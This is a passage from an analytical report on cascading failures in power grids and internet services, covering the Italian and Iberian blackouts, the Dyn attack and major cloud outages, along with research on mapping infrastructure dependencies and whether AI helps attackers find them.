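2. Swiss engineers tried to reconnect the first line, but a safety device prevented them.
3. At 03:11 the Swiss coordinator, ETRANS, telephoned the Italian grid operator, GRTN, and asked it to reduce imports by 300 MW. GRTN had done so by 03:21, but this was not enough.
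4. At 03:25 the second line also sagged towards a tree and shut down. The remaining lines into Italy overloaded, and within about 12 seconds Italy was on its own.
5. With too little power for its customers, the Italian grid slowed from its normal 50 cycles per second. After two and a half minutes it reached 47.5, the point at which power stations disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole grid collapsed.

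When Italy lost its imports, automatic defences disconnected about 10,900 MW of demand, far more than the 6,600 MW of missing supply. But Italian generators producing about 7,500 MW also shut down before the grid's frequency fell to 47.5 Hz. Many shut down because the overload just before the separation had lowered the voltage in northern Italy. UCTE's list of reasons why the larger units stopped includes turbine faults, low frequency and overheated exhaust gas. One minor cause came from another industry, when pressure dropped in a pipeline that supplied gas from metalworking. Loss of communications is not on the list. The list omits many small generators, so we can't entirely rule out that lost communications had some effect, but the two and a half minutes before the collapse left little time for one.

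Communications failed only hours later. At 06:31 GRTN's control centre in Rome became unable to monitor the grid around Florence and north of Rome, because a telecommunications network carrying its signals had failed. It lost contact with Naples and Palermo at 08:50, and could not monitor all these areas again until 13:17. The delay before these failures suggests that backup batteries had run down, although UCTE doesn't explain it. UCTE thought that the first loss "did not impact too much" on the time needed to restore service, but that the later one made it harder to coordinate work in the centre and south. Staff had to travel to some substations to operate the switches. The last customers waited more than 18 hours for their power to return.

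The loss of power disabled communications, which then slowed the return of power. This interdependency affected the recovery but not the collapse, which had ended hours earlier. Buldyrev and colleagues' mathematics doesn't depend on this example, but the Italian blackout is poor evidence that real grids collapse as their model does. Someone who had known about the telecommunications dependency might have found a way to prolong the blackout, but could hardly have made it bigger.

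Italy lost power because it depended on lines in another country. ETRANS had calculated correctly that losing the first line would overload the second. The response on its control-room checklist was to ask GRTN to turn off the pumps that were storing water for hydroelectric plants. The pumps were using about 3,500 MW, and GRTN could have stopped them in roughly five minutes. UCTE concluded that this would have made the system safe, but that the ETRANS operators did not realise how urgent the situation was. ETRANS said it told GRTN about the failed line and the overload, but GRTN said it heard only a request for 300 MW. Neither gave the investigators a recording.

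The national authorities drew different conclusions. The Swiss energy office, SFOE, blamed GRTN for reacting too slowly and considered the reasons in UCTE's interim report the trigger of the blackout, not its cause. The Italian and French regulators, AEEG and CRE (2004), complained that the Swiss office had given them no information and wanted the companies under investigation to take part in the inquiry.

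The operators all knew about much of the danger already. The same two Swiss lines had failed together in September 2000, and the Swiss, French and Italian operators had then agreed on an emergency procedure, which ETRANS did not follow before the collapse. But nobody expected the instability that shut down so many Italian power stations, and UCTE's committee wrote that nobody could have foreseen it with the knowledge of the time. In May 1993, most of Italy had also separated from the European grid, 4,100 MW short of power, and the emergency systems had handled the shortfall.

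### Iberia: a collapse inside one grid

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal tests whether a very large failure has to involve a second infrastructure. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association that succeeded UCTE, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The chair of ENTSO-E's board had already said that the panel's earlier findings gave no indication of a cyber-attack, according to *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* (The Sun, Malaysia, 2025).

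Some of the power in an alternating-current grid, known as reactive power, flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Voltage rises if too little equipment absorbs it. Spain relied on generators to absorb some of it, but generators disconnect when the voltage gets too high, to avoid damage. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

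At 12:32:57 generators producing 355 MW disconnected in southern Spain. Another 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 MW one second after that. Together these losses were about 2,000 MW, or 8% of the demand in mainland Spain. By 12:33:21 the connections to France and Morocco had also been lost, and the whole of mainland Spain and Portugal had no power. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the total loss at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, and says restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

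ENTSO-E describes several defences that failed for unrelated reasons:

- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage rose.
- Some conventional power stations did not absorb as much as the rules called for.
- Grid operators also had devices for absorbing reactive power, but only about 58% of that capacity was in use. Staff had to switch on the rest by hand, and there wasn't time.
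- Earlier that day, operators had stopped some dangerous oscillations by following an agreed procedure, which had the side effect of raising the voltage.
- Automatic systems cut off customers, as in Italy. This helps when power is short, but it couldn't stop a collapse that began with excessive voltage.

This sequence includes no failure in gas, water or telecommunications, so a blackout of two countries does not require a dependency between different infrastructures. A map of how electricity depends on other industries would not have warned of this one. Cross-system dependencies in the wider sense, between parts of the electricity industry, did play a part. Portugal had lost no generators before 12:33:18, and collapsed because of its connection to Spain. Within Spain, the grid operator relied on generating companies to control voltage. Both dependencies were among the most familiar facts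 about the Iberian grid.

The parties still dispute what people knew about the voltage problem. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, describes an accumulation of circumstances far beyond the usual safety standard, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one component. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports the claim by the association of large Spanish utilities that the operator left a structural weakness in voltage control uncorrected after many earlier alerts. Each side has a financial incentive to blame the other, since large claims for damages depend on the answer, including the one reported in Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E's panel left questions of liability to the national authorities.

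If the utilities are right, this was another known problem that nobody fixed. But the grid operator could not have seen everything. Small generators such as household solar systems also disconnected, and WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that some events occurred where grid operators could not fully observe the system. The owners of some generators that disconnected before the blackout had no recordings to explain why. Somebody probably knew about each contributing factor, such as the protection settings at a particular plant, without anybody knowing how the factors would combine.

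When the panel discussed the recovery, one of its leaders suggested guaranteeing telecommunications for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. Investigators in both Iberia and Italy treated this dependency as something that affects how long a blackout lasts.

### Who knew, and what an attacker could have used

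The five accidents do not fall neatly into three groups, because most of them involved more than one weakness. Sorting the weaknesses works better:

| Who knew beforehand | Weakness | Where the knowledge was |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who needed to act | Gas and electricity supplies in Texas relied on each other; the same two Swiss lines had failed together before | Official reports and agreed procedures |
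| One party only | The damp transformer at North Hyde; Heathrow's inability to ride out its loss; FirstEnergy's failed servers; the Swiss overload, if GRTN's account is right | Company records and control rooms |
| Nobody | The instability that ruined Italy's defences; the combined effect of voltage settings in Spain (in dispute) | Nowhere, because nobody had done the analysis |

AI would help an attacker differently with each group. A language model could easily have found the Texas loop, but so could anyone with a search engine, because FERC and NERC had published it. AI would only have saved the attacker some reading time. The facts in the second group were private, so an attacker would first have had to break into the company concerned, and could then have used AI to read the stolen files quickly.

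AI could in principle help attackers most with the third group, but these weaknesses are also the hardest to find. ENTSO-E's panel had 49 members and legal authority to investigate, and it published its final report almost 11 months after the blackout, with some of the data still missing. An outsider would have had to work out the same interactions in advance, with less data. A much more capable model would not remove that problem, because it comes more from missing measurements than from limited reasoning.

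Accidents show that fragile links exist, but they don't show that an attacker could find or trigger them. The European Commission's JRC compared the investigations of the 2003 blackouts and found that a trivial event, such as a tree touching a line, repeatedly combined with other problems that happened to be present. Italy's blackout required heavy imports, two line failures 24 minutes apart and an inadequate telephone request. An attacker who disabled the first line on another night might not have caused a blackout.

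Attackers do have some advantages over accidents. They can choose when to strike and disable several components at once, which a grid required to survive the loss of only one may not withstand. Accident reports also cover only links that have already failed, and investigators write them partly so that operators will repair those links. The reports would omit any dependency that no storm or fallen line has yet tested, so these five cases cannot show how many such dependencies exist.

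## Accident and attack reports from DNS and cloud services

Websites and apps depend on suppliers much as an airport depends on a substation, but one internet supplier can have customers on every continent. Many companies, for example, pay a specialist to run their Domain Name System (DNS) servers, which translate website names into the numerical addresses where traffic is sent. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), Xona Partners' study of a Canadian outage, describes DNS as "like an address book for the Internet". If the specialist's servers stop answering, visitors cannot find any of its customers' sites, even though the sites are still working. Devices keep copies of recent answers for a short time, so a site disappears for some people before others.

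Cloud companies create the same kind of shared dependency for databases, email and other services. Most of their large outages are accidents. The main exception is the 2016 attack on the DNS provider Dyn, which is the best real example supporting the view that dependencies matter more than sophisticated exploits.

### Dyn: a crude attack with wide effects

On 21 October 2016, attackers hit Dyn's servers with a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which sends a target more traffic than it can handle. Twitter, Netflix, PayPal, Amazon and other sites were unreachable or worked only intermittently for several hours, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*. At the height of the attack, about 75% of the monitoring company ThousandEyes' test locations worldwide got no answer from Dyn, Kephart reported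 in *The DDoS Attack on Dyn's DNS Infrastructure*.

The traffic came largely from a version of Mirai, a malicious program that took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers by trying factory-set passwords. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues call this method "unsophisticated", but Mirai infected about 600,000 devices at its peak. Mirai's source code had been public for three weeks when the attack took place.

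Many groups used versions of Mirai, so its record gives a rough idea of how much the choice of target matters when the weapon stays much the same. Over five months, Antonakakis and colleagues logged 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims, among them game servers, a Russian cooking blog and an Italian politician's website. A month before the attack on Dyn, attackers used Mirai to put one blog, run by the security journalist Brian Krebs, out of action. That attack reached 623 gigabits per second, far more than any DDoS attack publicly disclosed until then. The most frequent victim was Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company, with 616 attacks, but people still dispute whether these did much harm to Liberia's internet as a whole.

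The attacks varied in length and force, which limits the comparison. But the attack on Dyn used an ordinary technique, so it probably caused so much disruption mainly because so many other companies relied on Dyn.

### Did the attackers mean to hit everyone else?

AI probably doesn't help infrastructure attackers mainly by finding hidden dependencies. In one attack, a group wanted to take the PlayStation Network, Sony's online gaming service, offline for a sustained period, according to court documents cited by the U.S. Department of Justice. A member of the group, who was a juvenile at the time of the attack, pleaded guilty in 2020.

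The record of the attack supports the defendant's account of a narrow aim, which a defendant has an incentive to give. Antonakakis and colleagues observed 23 attack commands against Dyn in just under six hours. The first commands targeted only Dyn, and later ones targeted Dyn and PlayStation together. All the Dyn addresses under attack were linked to PlayStation's DNS servers. Between the attacks on Dyn, the same network of infected devices attacked Xbox Live and companies that host games. Antonakakis and colleagues conclude that the attackers were likely aiming at gaming and that the damage to Dyn's other customers was incidental.

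The attackers therefore used only one dependency, PlayStation's reliance on Dyn. They needed no research to find it, because DNS works only if anyone can look up which servers answer for a name. Twitter's and PayPal's reliance on Dyn was equally public but does not seem to have influenced the attackers' choice. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue.

The attackers did not mind the wider damage either. They could hardly have missed it by 22:17 UTC, more than 11 hours after the first attack, yet they then launched a final attack on Dyn and PlayStation that lasted ten hours.

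Most of the harm from the Dyn attack fell on systems other than the intended target. The attackers had not planned this, though it is what one would expect of attackers who understood dependencies well. The case is strong evidence that a shared dependency can make a crude attack very damaging, but weak evidence that attackers look for such dependencies.

### Outages that hampered their own repair

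On 4 October 2021, an outage took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide. It lasted more than six hours according to the Uptime Institute, which studies the reliability of data centres, and more than seven according to the monitoring company ThousandEyes. A faulty change to the routers between Facebook's data centres had interrupted traffic. When Facebook's DNS servers could no longer reach the data centres, they stopped announcing their location to the rest of the internet, so nobody could find them even though they were still running. Communications of the ACM traces the outage to a bug in an audit tool. Facebook declined to give further details about the bug.

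Facebook's staff depended on the same network as its users. They lost company email and internal messaging, and could not get into their offices because their digital badges had stopped working, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021). ThousandEyes thinks more than DNS had failed, because Facebook's highly skilled network team would otherwise have fixed the outage sooner. The outage also affected companies with no connection to Facebook. So many phones and computers kept trying to reach its services that the internet slowed down and some mobile networks had problems, the Uptime Institute notes.

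Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, had similar trouble for much longer. Its network failed early on 8 July 2022, and the company finished restoring service about 26 hours later. More than 12 million customers lost their mobile, home or business connections.

Rogers was upgrading its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. In the sixth of seven phases, staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core. The core routers had no protection against overload and crashed within minutes. Rogers had originally rated the upgrade high-risk, but because the earlier phases had succeeded, its risk formula rated this one low-risk. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory first.

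The engineers then needed the broken network in order to repair it. They couldn't reach the equipment remotely, and many couldn't phone each other until Rogers sent out SIM cards from rival companies. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. Xona Partners assessed the outage for the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator, and concluded that the lack of separate access for repairs had prolonged it. Xona relied mainly on information from Rogers, but this conclusion is unfavourable to Rogers.

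Many customers could not call 9-1-1, the emergency number, partly because their phones did not automatically switch to another company's network. A phone with no signal can often place an emergency call that way, but Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting. According to the fuller version of the study, the CRTC's *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, Rogers took almost four hours to warn the companies that connect 9-1-1 calls. The organisation that distributes public emergency alerts contacted Rogers after learning of the outage from the news.

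Payments failed too. Interac runs a Canadian debit card network and e-Transfer, a money transfer service, which together handled nearly 25 million transactions on a normal day. According to *Alert!*, an incident notice from the Canadian financial services company Central 1, e-Transfer failed at 4:45 in the morning, two minutes after Rogers deleted the filter. The service was not fully back until 5:24 the next day.

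Interac had prepared for a failed connection by giving both its services redundant networks on separate circuits, and its suppliers had promised round-the-clock availability. But all the circuits relied on Rogers' core network. Interac said at the time that its networks "should not have been so vulnerable" to maintenance work at Rogers. It then began adding a second telecommunications company, and Interac (2023) reported finishing in June 2023, almost a year later. The work took time because Interac had to do it with the banks and other institutions on its network.

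### Amazon: a short fault and a long outage

Thousands of businesses use the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). Late on 19 October 2025, the DNS record for its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia became empty, so programs trying to connect could not find it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes this to a timing fault in the software that updates these records.

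AWS ran three independent copies of this software so that the system would keep working if one failed. One copy was running unusually late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. A second copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the list that was now in use. This left no addresses, and the software could not correct the error by itself. Running several copies made this clash possible.

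Engineers restored the record after a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted for fourteen and a half:

- AWS's service for renting virtual servers used DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines. While the database was unreachable, the service gradually lost track of them. When the database returned, the service tried to register so many machines that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually cleared the queue by slowing new work and restarting some of the systems.
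- New virtual servers then started without working network connections, because a second system had a backlog of settings to send out.
- A third system, which checks whether servers are healthy, treated some of the new ones as broken even though they were only waiting for their settings. It removed them and put them back repeatedly, and in the process took working capacity out of service.

Each of these systems failed because it depended on another. This cascade took place almost entirely inside AWS, but its effects reached much further. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, and people who rang call centres that used AWS software heard busy tones, error messages or silence.

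The outage also affected some customers who had chosen data centres elsewhere. Users of an AWS data analysis service in every region lost one method of signing in for about an hour and a half because a defect made the service query a system in Virginia. AWS's customer support site switched to another region, as designed, but locked out legitimate users because it received wrong information about their accounts.

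### Microsoft and other outages of 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed around the world. This outage resembled a cascade in a power grid more closely than the other outages did, because working machines had to take over the load of failed ones. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in Windows that made servers freeze under heavy load. The defect dated from July. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) explains that Microsoft's load tests had missed it because they used less powerful servers.

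Three ordinary conditions exposed the defect. Nearly 14% of the capacity of the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange was out of service. Traffic from Teams, the chat and meetings service, had been moved onto the same servers about 15 hours earlier. North American traffic then reached its daily peak. As servers froze, Microsoft's systems automatically passed their traffic to the remaining servers, which then froze too, until more than 80% had stopped responding. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure but did not. Within an hour, Exchange traffic worldwide had fallen by 84%.

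Recovery was slow for much the same reason as at AWS. Phones and computers kept trying to connect and immediately overwhelmed each server that came back. Infoblox measured almost 18 hours before service began to return to normal. Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, puts the figure at nearly 24 hours and says the outage reached 74 countries and territories.

Teams moved to other servers when the gateway failed, but Exchange couldn't. The ability to move traffic protected Teams but added to the load that brought down Exchange. Similarly, in Brummitt and colleagues' model of networks that share load, a link that lowers the risk for one network can raise it for another.

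Two other outages that autumn, neither of them an attack, spread from one infrastructure to another in the strict sense. In October, a fault in an underground power cable cut the main electricity supply to a Google data centre in London, and incorrect settings in its power-control equipment delayed its recovery. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reports that services had problems for about six hours, affecting banks, courts and hospitals. On 13 November, a telecommunications failure at air traffic control centres led the US aviation authority to stop departures nationwide, and airlines cancelled 12,462 flights that day, according to Kerravala.

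### What customers could have known

In all of these cases, customers knew which company they relied on, but they usually did not know how its systems relied on one another.

| Outage | Known to customers | Hidden from customers | Known to the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyn, 2016 | Which DNS provider they used | That attackers would hit it to reach a different customer | It knew which customers shared its servers, but not that one of them would attract an attack |
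| Facebook, 2021 | That one company owned all the apps | That a single fault could remove all of them | It knew its own network, but apparently not the bug |
| Rogers, 2022 | That they relied on Rogers | That mobile service, fixed lines and backup circuits shared one core | Yes, the shared core was a design choice |
| Amazon, 2025 | Which AWS services and region they used | How those services relied on each other and, in some cases, on Virginia | It knew the general design, but not the timing fault |
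| Microsoft, 2026 | That their email ran on Exchange Online | That Teams had moved its traffic to the same servers | It knew about the move, but not the defect |

Interac could probably have found its problem by asking Rogers whether the circuits shared any equipment. Asking would not have revealed the faults at AWS or Microsoft to customers, because those companies did not know about them.

Customers also have little information about their suppliers' suppliers. Kephart notes that the attack on Dyn affected sites only loosely connected to Dyn, including the ThousandEyes blog on which the analysis appeared. The internet services company Cloudflare (2026) reported that it accidentally withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses in February 2026. According to a ThousandEyes analysis that Haranas cites, some of those affected may not have realised that Cloudflare was the cause.

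### Dyn compared with the accidents

The accidents confirm that harm can depend far more on what fails than on how it fails. Rogers deleted one filter and cut off over 12 million customers for about a day, while the attack on Dyn used tens of thousands of infected devices and disrupted sites for several hours.

An outsider could not easily have caused most of the accidents, though. Those at Facebook, Rogers, AWS and Microsoft each began with a change or defect inside the provider's own systems, which an attacker would have had to enter or understand in detail. Dyn's attackers did not have to break in, because a DNS server has to accept requests from strangers and anyone with enough machines can try to overwhelm it. The Dyn attack therefore supports the claim that dependency matters more than sophistication only for attacks that need no access. For other attacks, such as those on a waterworks'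 controls, a lack of break-in skill or process knowledge may still be the main limit on attackers.

AI could add little to what attackers already know about the largest shared dependencies. It is well known that many organisations rely on Amazon and Microsoft, and in 2016 anyone could look up who used Dyn. A model might help uncover a dependency like Interac's dependence on a shared core, but the evidence for it was in Rogers' network designs, which outsiders could not read.

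Drone strikes on AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 are a second case in which attackers deliberately damaged a shared provider. Haranas reports that the strikes cut power to the buildings, caused outages and forced customers to move their work elsewhere, and interprets them as governments turning data centres into weapons. As with Dyn, the disruption to customers does not by itself show that the attackers chose the target to cause it.

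Mirai's record also suggests that its users were not limited mainly by ignorance of dependencies. They could easily have found other widely shared providers, but many of their thousands of attacks targeted game servers and small websites. Most of these attackers seem to have wanted to knock particular people or games offline. Knowing more about dependencies would have made little difference to them, although it might help a group that wanted to do as much damage as possible.

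## Research that maps dependencies, and what AI adds to it

An attacker who wanted to disrupt as many services as possible would need to know which systems the others rely on. Defenders map these dependencies for power, water and gas with the operators' help. Researchers with no inside access have tried to do the same for parts of the internet. Their work shows how much an outsider can learn and how much effort it takes, which is the baseline for judging what AI adds.

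### Which suppliers websites rely on

*Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, 2020) examines whether websites became less dependent on single suppliers after the attack on Dyn. It identifies who supplied DNS, content delivery and certificate checking to the 100,000 most popular websites. A content delivery company keeps copies of a site's pages and images on servers near its visitors. A certificate authority vouches that a secure website is genuine, and browsers may ask it whether a site's certificate is still valid.

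Kashaf and colleagues call a site's dependency on a supplier critical if the site has no alternative when that supplier fails. In 2020, 89% of the sites critically depended on an outside company for at least one of the three services, and about 40% critically depended on one of three DNS companies.

A website's suppliers have suppliers of their own. Certificate authorities need DNS, for example, and when Kashaf and colleagues included this indirect dependence, the share of sites that critically depended on the top three DNS companies rose from 40% to 72%. One DNS company was critical to about 1% of the sites directly, but to 25% once they included its customers' customers. A website's owner can easily miss such a dependency, having no contract with the DNS company and perhaps never having heard of it. The three researchers found these dependencies using measurements taken from one location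 on the US East Coast.

The attack on Dyn had changed little. Kashaf and colleagues checked the 2016 list of popular sites in both years, and critical dependency on outside DNS companies had risen by 4.7 percentage points. About 10.7% of the sites had given up running their own DNS in favour of a single outside supplier, while 6% had done the reverse. Among the 100 most popular sites, critical dependency fell by two points. The market also became more concentrated, except in content delivery:

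| | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| DNS companies that together served 80% of sites | 2,705 | 54 |
| Content delivery companies that together served 80% of sites using them | 3 | 5 |
| Certificate authorities that together served 80% of sites using them | 5 | 3 |
| Sites critically dependent on the top three DNS companies | 29.3% | 40% |

Dyn served only about 2% of the 100,000 sites in 2016, far fewer than the leading DNS companies. The attack on it still caused wide disruption because its customers included some of the world's most popular sites. Even an accurate count of dependencies therefore predicts harm poorly.

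The word "critical" also rests on assumptions. Kashaf and colleagues did not test which parts of a page a content delivery company supplied, so some sites might have stayed usable without it. Many browsers load a page anyway if the certificate authority doesn't answer, though a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. In 2016 a certificate authority mistakenly marked valid certificates as revoked, which kept people out of sites such as Dropbox and the Guardian, and the error lasted more than a week. Kashaf and colleagues also could not measure how much traffic each supplier could withstand, because companies keep such data private. An attacker planning a flood like the one that hit Dyn would need to know this.

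### Cables that share a route

Physical cables are harder to observe than DNS records. In *InterTubes*, Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015) mapped the long-distance fibre-optic network of the United States from providers' published maps and public records, which meant sifting through hundreds of documents. Their map contains 542 conduits, the tubes or trenches that hold the cables, used by 20 providers. About 90% of the conduits hold cables from at least two providers, more than half hold cables from at least four, and twelve hold cables from more than 17.

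Providers share conduits because digging new ones is expensive. As a result, a customer who buys a main connection from one company and a backup from another may get two cables in the same trench. Durairajan and colleagues calculated that a provider could avoid most of the risk in the twelve most crowded conduits by using one or two other existing conduits.

The researchers who made the map say it is incomplete. Data on internet traffic also suggested that some conduits had more users than the documents showed. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) compared the lengths of the mapped links with newly obtained lengths. Many matched closely, but many differed significantly, partly because some pairs of cities are connected by several fibre routes. The map is good evidence that conduit sharing is common, but it is less reliable about any particular cable.

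It also gives little information about what a cut would do. Durairajan and colleagues chose not to calculate how many cuts would split the US network, partly because the map was incomplete and partly for security reasons. They thought a split was very unlikely because traffic could take other routes through undersea cables.

Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, asked how well public data can reveal that a backup shares a physical route with the connection it is meant to replace. They define an index of overlap between two paths:

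*overlap = hazard-weighted resources that both paths use ÷ hazard-weighted resources that either path uses*.

The index is 0 if the paths share nothing physical and 1 if they share everything. Sahoo and Acharya don't calculate it for any real pair of paths, because usually only the carriers know what each path runs through. They instead tested three public clues that two connections might fail together:

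- Two operators list equipment in the same buildings. Among 47 operators, the median pair from the same region had some overlap, while the median pair from different regions had none.
- Two undersea cables come ashore within 25 km of each other. On twelve intercontinental routes, this was true of between 31% and 100% of the pairs of cables. It was also true of ten of the eleven pairs that are known to have been damaged together in 2024.
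- Two networks lose connections within the same minute during a known incident. This happened in none of the twelve pairs they expected to be affected, but in 44% of trials in which they had shuffled the timing at random.

Sahoo and Acharya rejected the timing clue. It had sounded as reasonable as the others, and only testing it against records of real damage showed that it was useless. The landing clue did much better, but on two of the twelve routes every pair of cables met the 25 km rule, so it cannot distinguish risky pairs from safer ones on those routes. Neither surviving clue can confirm that two particular paths overlap, so they present both as reasons to ask a carrier for proof.

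### Is a compilation more dangerous than its parts?

More than a decade before InterTubes, Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, mapped US fibre-optic networks and the businesses and industries they served. His dissertation became a public controversy in July 2003, when the *Washington Post* published *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat* (Blumenfeld, 2003). Gorman had found all his information on public websites, according to Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much*.

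Richard Clarke, who had led the White House's work on cyber-terrorism, told Gorman to hand the dissertation in for a grade and then burn it. That remark comes from a radio interview transcribed by WNYC Studios. In the same interview, Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that Gorman had created anything new, since the information was already public, and argued that a terrorist would not need a dissertation to find a weak point.

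Rappaport recounts in *On the Map* that Gorman published the dissertation and put the more sensitive material in a separate report. He then co-founded a mapping company, and the Department of Homeland Security became one of its main clients. By 2015 the department's research portal was distributing the InterTubes data.

Clarke and Aftergood disagreed about whether combining public facts creates a new danger. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, came close to testing this in 2004. Federal agencies had withdrawn many maps and databases after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government wanted to know whether such material really helped attackers. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, summarise what RAND found:

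| Stage of the study | Count |
|---|---|
| Federal programmes and offices that published geographic data | 465 |
| Datasets chosen for a closer look because they seemed likeliest to describe critical sites | 629 |
| Datasets potentially useful to an attacker | Fewer than 6% |
| Datasets both useful and hard to replace from other sources | Fewer than 1% |
| Datasets without which an attack would be impossible | 0 |

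RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) found that only four federal databases were both useful to attackers and hard to replace, and that agencies had already withdrawn them. The researchers also examined more than 300 sources outside the federal government and often found the same or better information there.

RAND's explanation was that attackers can easily find a target but struggle to plan an attack on it. Planning requires current details of the site's layout, security and weaknesses, which operators seldom publish. Attackers would be more likely to get these by watching the site, reading engineering textbooks or asking people who knew that kind of plant. This suggests that process knowledge is scarcer than knowledge of which target to choose, although RAND mainly considered physical attacks.

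The study doesn't prove that maps are harmless, for two reasons. RAND's full report makes an exception for choke points in power or telecommunications networks that are "not obvious or widely known", which are much like hidden dependencies. RAND also didn't examine what new information an attacker might create by combining sources, because it lacked time and the question was outside its assignment. Aftergood's argument therefore holds for most single datasets, but RAND didn't test it for compilations like Gorman's. That gap matters more now because language models make reading and combining hundreds of documents much easier.

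### What defenders collect

Argonne and other US national laboratories study dependencies for the government using information that outsiders lack, which they get from operators' data, staff interviews and site visits. Public maps can show where a substation is, but analysts have to ask the staff of a waterworks how losing that substation would affect it.

*An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling* (Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues, 2026) lists the evidence that such work can require, including equipment inventories, network and process diagrams, control settings, maintenance procedures, interviews and walkthroughs. No single source is complete, and some contradict each other. In one of the paper's examples, an operator mentions in an interview that a pump needs a manual restart after its controller fails. A diagram might show that the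 pump depends on the controller, but not that someone has to restart it by hand.

This approach mostly requires people's time and the operators' trust. Each operator can describe only its own side of a connection, so an analyst studying Interac, for example, would have had to question Rogers too.

### What AI has added so far

US Energy Department officials are using AI to model dependencies and say it is also helping them find vulnerabilities in the grid, Federal News Network reported in November 2026. This shows that defenders find AI useful, but not how often it is wrong. Academic studies give more detail.

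*Towards an Agentic Workflow for Internet Measurement Research* (Ramanathan, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes ArachNet, a system of four AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. ArachNet turns a question in plain English into a program for analysing the internet. One agent breaks the question into parts, another chooses tools, a third writes the program, and the fourth saves useful pieces for reuse.

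In one test, Ramanathan and colleagues asked ArachNet which countries would suffer if a certain undersea cable failed. Experts had already written software to answer such questions, but ArachNet had only the more basic functions on which that software was built. It wrote about 250 lines of code that followed much the same steps as the experts' software and produced similar results. In another test, it combined four sets of tools to analyse how cable failures might spread, a task that usually takes specialists days.

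This is mainly evidence of speed. People had already built the cable map and the measurement tools, written a catalogue of what each tool could do for the agents to use, and improved the agents' instructions whenever early versions missed something. ArachNet may let someone without the specialists' training do an analysis they otherwise couldn't, but the dependencies it reports come from maps that experts had already made. Matching the experts' software also doesn't show that either system would correctly predict a real cable failure. *Airavat* (2026) describes a system that uses three of the same agents and adds steps to verify and validate their work.

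Nurjahan and colleagues tested a harder task, which was to extract dependencies from documents that nobody had turned into a map. They used nine documents about gas, water and electricity systems, three of them synthetic. Three language models each read every document and listed its components and the dependencies between them. Software then checked the lists against the text, merged duplicates and discarded dependencies whose two ends it couldn't identify. The researchers compared the result with an answer key that they had prepared by hand:

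| | In the answer key | In the AI-generated list | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 284 | 2,692 | 197 |
| Pairs of components linked in the right direction | 102 | 215 | 4 |
| Dependencies correct in every respect | 102 | 218 | 1 |

The system found 69% of the components but only one of the 102 dependencies. AI may still be able to find dependencies, since the models tested had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on local computers, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. The scoring was also strict. A plural instead of a singular could count as a mismatch, and the answer key left out ambiguous dependencies, so some answers marked wrong may have been right. Nurjahan and colleagues intended the system's list for human reviewers but scored it before any review.

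A component usually has a name in the text, but a dependency often has to be inferred from several sentences, and its direction is easy to get wrong. The system checked the models' 3,215 proposed dependencies against the passages they cited and rated less than half as clearly supported. The models also rarely proposed the same dependencies. Of the 221 that passed all the checks, only six came from more than one model.

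A stronger model would probably fix many of these errors, because the answers were in the documents. But Nurjahan and colleagues required both ends of each dependency to belong to the same project, so they mostly tested how the parts of one system rely on each other. Dependencies between systems are a different problem. Discovering that two companies' circuits meet in a third company's equipment could require documents from all three, and the crucial one may be private or may not exist.

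### From a plausible link to a consequential one

Even a complete and accurate list of dependencies would not show which failures matter. That depends on whether there is a backup, how long it lasts, whether it relies on the same supplier, and whether staff can do the work by hand.

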